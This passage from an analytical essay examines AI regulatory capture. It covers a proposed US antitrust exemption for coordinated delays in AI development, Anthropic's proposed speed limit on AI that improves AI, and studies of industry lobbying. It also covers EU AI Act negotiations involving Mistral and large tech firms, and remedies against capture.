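Congress was considering an antitrust exemption for AI companies before Amodei published his September 2026 essay. Semafor's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had sought a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier that year.

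A House amendment from the same year shows how such an exemption could work. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) would have protected companies that shared information about serious AI security risks. It would also have let them coordinate "delaying or otherwise limiting" the training, testing, release or use of AI if their only purpose was to reduce such risks.

The amendment included some sensible safeguards. Before delaying anything, the companies would have to tell the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) which risk they were addressing and how far the restriction went. If someone sued them, they would have to prove they had acted in good faith and only for safety. The attorney general or the FTC could ask a court to stop an agreement that was insincere or unreasonably anticompetitive.

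But the companies would not have to wait for approval, and the amendment set no end date for a delay. The notices would also be secret, so a start-up that suspected its larger rivals of agreeing to hold back a product could not read what they had told the government.

The text also had a gap, because the clause saying that the exemption did not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or exchanging price information applied only to the part of the amendment on sharing information, not to the part on coordinated delays. A court would probably reject price-fixing anyway, since it could hardly count as a safety measure. A boycott is more worrying, because companies might describe a joint refusal to serve certain customers as a limit on dangerous use. The risks covered by the amendment included distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, if it created a serious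 danger or benefited a Chinese company. Stopping it could protect national security, but would also protect the leading companies from cheaper competitors.

Federal officials were hostile to the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that sought safety rules and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) wanted safety talks under a different structure and called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

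The two requests that Ferguson mentioned are compatible. A company that wants everyone to slow down might ask Congress for a law and, in case none passes, for an exemption that lets companies make an agreement. With a law, Congress sets the limit and companies need neither an agreement nor an exemption, while an exemption alone lets the companies decide what to delay and for how long. A company that kept asking for the exemption after a binding limit was on offer would deserve Ferguson's suspicion.

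An agreement would look much less like a cartel if an independent body decided when a delay began and ended. Tying the delay to a published safety test rather than a date would also help. The first company to solve the problem could then release its model first, so rivals would still compete, but on safety. The notices should be public except for details that would help an attacker, and each delay should expire unless the independent body renewed it. The companies' representatives should have no reason to discuss prices, customers or launch plans. Latta's amendment would have met few of these conditions.

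### The speed limit of November

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), relied more on law, proposing legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait before using a new frontier model in research on its successors. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, put the proposed legal wait at 60 to 90 days.

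Anthropic said it would begin with a voluntary wait of 14 days and would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. A member of a cartel normally cuts production only if the others do too, so slowing down unilaterally is some evidence of sincerity. But 14 days is short. A company that finishes a new frontier model every 180 days could still use its newest model for this research 92 percent of the time. A 90-day wait would reduce that to half. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the promise "lame".

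The six-week delay could hurt Anthropic more, since a rival might use the time to overtake it. But Parekh reported that shares in Anthropic, by then a public company, rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors expected a large sacrifice.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also thought the plan too modest. He writes for the AI Futures Project, which wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China would allow. A pause that long would centralize control much more than anything Anthropic had asked for, and it would stop the leading companies from releasing better models.

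Anthropic's voluntary wait applies to models that advance "the frontier of capabilities". If the law used the same test, a company still catching up could start using its newest model immediately while the leader waited. But someone would have to decide which models advanced the frontier, and if the leading companies chose the benchmarks, they could influence when a challenger's exemption ended, even without an agreement among themselves.

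## What studies of industry influence have found

A leaked draft or a Senate hearing shows what one company wanted at one moment, and critics can pick the examples that suit their case. Some researchers have tried to study industry influence more systematically by interviewing policy experts, classifying news stories and counting the evidence in comments to federal agencies. Their studies mostly describe companies pressing for weaker rules. The methods are better at showing how companies try to influence policy than whether they succeed.

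### Seventeen interviews in early 2024

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, academics and other researchers, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a charitable foundation. Four interviews were with people at European or British organisations. They found experts through published lists, web searches and personal referrals, and tried to include a range of political views. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time.

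In each interview, Wei presented a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two co-authors coded the transcripts independently, and the other two authors settled their disagreements.

| Channel of influence | Example from the interviews | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Warning that regulation would lose a race with China | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings and salon dinners | 13 |
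| Influence over academics | Funding university laboratories | 10 |
| Managing information | Withholding details of training data | 9 |
| Status | Promoting "builders" as the people who really understand AI | 7 |
| Influence over the media | Paying for sponsored content | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Andreessen Horowitz's promise to fund like-minded candidates | 4 |
| Overloading officials with information | Flooding a NIST consultation with comments | 1 |

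The count for agenda-setting only partly supports the complaint that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Most of the examples were arguments against regulation, such as the claim that a country must choose between safety and innovation. But one ethics researcher objected that attention to text and image generators lets companies avoid questions about police and military uses.

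Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of them thought developers were not yet seeking regulatory moats because they had not managed to commercialise their products. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic, for one, now earns billions of dollars.

The former congressional staffer gave a more durable reason for a company to want a rule. A large company can have its existing practices written into law, which costs it little and forces competitors "to be operating at that level". Anthropic's later support for SB 53 fits this explanation, but it also fits others.

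Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The US had almost no rules for such systems, so interviewees had almost none to cite as examples of capture.

The 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues can show which kinds of influence informed people had noticed, but not how common each kind was or which ones worked. Wei and colleagues did not choose their experts at random, and the table may have prompted some answers. Even in a random sample, 10 mentions out of 17 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 36 to 78 percent. The interviews also took place before the fights over SB 1047 and SB 53, so they are a poor guide to how companies behave when a binding bill is close to passing.

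### A hundred news stories

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 patterns of corporate influence, drawn partly from research on the tobacco, oil and drug industries. It found 249 instances of these patterns in 100 news articles.

The most common patterns involved shaping public debate and what Birhane and colleagues call elusion of law, such as ignoring or stretching copyright, privacy, antitrust or labour rules. In 49 of the articles, they also found an argument used to justify the influence. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

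The 11 recurring arguments nearly all favour lighter, later or voluntary rules. None is a warning of catastrophe used to justify strict rules, although about a third of the Reuters stories in the sample came from the months around the Bletchley Park summit, when such warnings were prominent. This is some evidence against the idea that companies mainly use fear to get regulation. But the researchers started from the tactics of tobacco companies, so they may not have been looking for companies that ask for rules.

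The choice of stories strongly affected the results. Birhane and colleagues drew 25 articles from a collection that experts had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around three global AI summits, with headlines containing words such as "antitrust", "Musk" or "regulation". Lobbying appeared in 10 of the 25 shared articles but only 2 of the 75 from Reuters. Neither figure measures how often lobbying shapes AI policy, because reporters cover the influence they can see and may miss a quiet amendment.

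Coding the stories also required considerable judgement. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles and had no patterns in common for 35. They then agreed on final labels by discussion.

Some of the patterns also aren't capture in the usual sense. A company that breaks a privacy law has evaded a regulator, but that is capture only if the industry's influence explains why the regulator let it. Another pattern, "playing victim", covers public complaints about unfair rules, so it could be hard to tell a fair complaint from a cynical one. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether any tactic changed a policy. They still want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but their count of news stories isn't enough to support that conclusion.

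### Why safety rules may attract capture

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf is more worried about harmful safety rules than most of Wei's interviewees were. In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (Metcalf, 2025), he describes capture as powerful organisations using regulations to "unjustly enrich themselves" and argues that AI safety has enormous potential for this kind of capture.

Dickinson cites Metcalf for three reasons why high-tech industries such as AI are especially susceptible to regulatory capture: they innovate quickly, they know more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Fast innovation widens the knowledge gap because what officials learn soon goes out of date.

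Metcalf fears that captured rules would unjustly entrench incumbents and raise barriers that harm small developers and the public. For example, a start-up might have to pay for precautions against a danger its models do not pose, and its customers might pay higher prices, while the company that shaped the rule benefits. Because large majorities support AI regulation in surveys, voters might not notice that a popular safety law had these effects.

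These are good reasons to expect capture, but they do not show whether it would make rules stricter or weaker. A company that knows more than its regulator can exaggerate a danger to get a strict rule or hide one to get a weak rule. Its choice probably depends on whether it would lose more from new competitors or from restrictions on its own products. In the disputes over SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act, the largest companies mostly behaved as if they feared the restrictions more.

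### Public comments and lobbying records

If companies capture agencies by burying them in technical material, public comments on proposed rules should show signs of it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this on 2,664 comments submitted to ten federal agencies across 40 AI consultations. They excluded very short attachments and mass campaigns, used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the results against comments they had labelled by hand.

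In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, government bodies and civil-society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture an agency through information. This agrees with Wei's interviews, in which only one expert mentioned overloading officials.

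However, citation counts do not show what a company asked for or whether it got it. A company that can arrange a private meeting has less need to cite sources in a public letter. An agency's reference to a comment does not prove influence either. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of such references came with no change to the binding text.

Lobbying records show companies' spending more clearly than their goals. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of people lobbying Washington on AI rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of them. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025. That sum covers all their technology lobbying, so it is a poor measure of their lobbying on AI alone.

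Their requests are easier to see in the dispute over the EU's code of practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that an investigation by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, found that the largest technology companies had pressed the European Commission to weaken the code. The US government had also written to object to it. Birhane and colleagues write that successive drafts weakened the code until protections for human rights became optional. The EU has since postponed some of the Act's other duties to 2027 and 2028, according to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026).

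In Washington, OpenAI opposed prior approval in 2025, but by mid-2026 it was planning to push for mandatory evaluations. The interviews and the news study cover earlier years, so they would not reflect this change.

### Lighter duties in the name of challengers

Small companies can also seek weak rules, and larger ones may benefit. The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the AI Act set requirements for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). They wanted the Act to regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself, and opposed "un-tested norms".

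*Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) attributes their position mainly to a wish to protect two European start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which had lobbied for broad open-source exceptions. Two of Wei's interviewees independently raised the case of Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. O had been known as a critic of the technology industry, but after helping to found Mistral, he lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company.

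An earlier proposal would have bound only the major providers, most of them American. The three governments preferred a code for large and small companies alike, with no penalties at first, even though the earlier proposal seems ideal for a European challenger, since only its larger rivals would have paid for compliance. The governments worried that customers would trust smaller European providers less if the rules didn't bind them, The Decoder reported. Their code would have spared Google and OpenAI duties that the earlier proposal placed on them but not on Mistral.

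The American companies were already lobbying in the same direction. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reported that 66 percent of European Parliament members' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests, up from 56 percent in the previous four years. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) concluded that Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the large technology companies had together captured the negotiations, and that the large companies had won a major victory.

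The final deal of December 2023 was stricter than the three governments had wanted. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose AI models have had to provide technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. *Studying AI Act Mentions* explains that developers of a small number of the most capable models also have extra duties because of the wider risks those models pose. The claim by Corporate Europe Observatory and its allies that the deal "largely exempted" general-purpose AI now looks exaggerated.

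It is hard to show that the lighter rules helped Europe's challengers. Fortune (2025) reported that by January 2025, well-funded start-ups in Germany and Britain had faltered or stopped making major models, leaving Mistral nearly alone. The Act's duties for these models had not yet begun, so compliance costs can't have been the direct cause. Raising enough money to compete was probably a larger problem. Soon after the deal, Microsoft invested about $16 million in Mistral. Jacobin (2024) presented this as a sign of how European start-ups come to depend on American capital and distribution. The investment was small and does not show that Mistral had been lobbying for Microsoft.

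The large American companies were more certain to gain, because they avoided some obligations whether or not Mistral succeeded. Companies that build products on general-purpose models may have lost, since they need information from the supplier to check their own products. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* presents a theoretical model in which weak safety rules aimed mainly at these downstream companies can lead to less investment in safety than no rules at all. The supplier might, for example, do less because it expects its customers to do more.

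Whether this was capture depends on how much the stricter duties would have benefited the public. The negotiations moved towards what industry wanted, and its lobbying plausibly helped. But France and Germany also had their own reasons to want a national champion, and might have fought for one without Cédric O's lobbying. The case shows that lobbying on behalf of small companies does not guarantee that they will benefit most, and the same caution applies when American investors claim to speak for them.

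Mistral kept pressing for lighter treatment. According to BeBeez, its founders signed a letter with Mercedes-Benz and Siemens Energy in 2025, during a campaign to pause enforcement of the EU AI Act.

### Remedies

Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government, funding researchers and auditors independently of industry, and giving civil society a say before officials write a first draft. They also suggest stricter limits on people moving between government and industry, and independent review of rules. Birhane and colleagues want binding rules for contact between officials and companies, declarations of conflicts of interest, and more support for investigative journalism, lawsuits and labour organising.

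Neither team tested these remedies on AI policy, so the ratings below are rough judgements.

| Remedy | Against strict rules that shut out rivals | Against weak rules |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, well-funded regulators | Moderate | Strong |
| Published meetings and drafts | Moderate | Moderate |
| Waiting periods between jobs | Moderate | Moderate |
| Early access for civil society | Weak, unless small developers also take part | Strong |
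| Independent money for researchers and auditors | Weak | Strong |
| Independent review of each rule | Strong, if reviewers examine competition | Moderate |

An expert regulator does not have to accept a company's word that a test is impossible or that a model is safe. It can also process applications faster, which helps newcomers. But even an expert regulator may administer an unnecessary licence, which newcomers would still have to get.

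Most of the experts in Wei's study doubted that transparency would be enough. The record since then is a little more encouraging. Reporters had to obtain unpublished documents to discover that OpenAI's and Anthropic's private requests differed from their public statements, but within weeks of the leak, Anthropic promised to revise its draft. If companies had to publish the legislative text they give to officials, critics could examine it without a leak.

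Waiting periods would slow moves like O's, but government needs people who understand the industry, and some of them will not take a public job that limits their next one.

Involving more campaigners works well against weak rules because they can notice what a company has left out, but it could make a barrier to entry worse. It adds what Yandle calls Baptists (sincere campaigners) without removing the bootleggers (companies that profit from the rules), and the Baptists may support a costly requirement without asking whether a small company could meet it. Policymakers should therefore also consult small and open-source developers, though Mistral's example suggests that these developers will ask for weaker rules for themselves.

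*Both eyes open* (2023) proposes a different solution, a market of many private regulators with overlapping duties, which it argues would be harder to capture than a single public agency. A start-up that one regulator treated unfairly could go to another, which offers some protection against barriers to entry. But developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator, a weakness that critics also found in Anthropic's draft bill. The paper concedes that it has not solved capture and calls for formal tests to detect collusion between regulators and companies. Metcalf's article also reviews several proposed remedies and, according to the summary on Longterm Wiki, finds them insufficient or too poorly developed to rely on.
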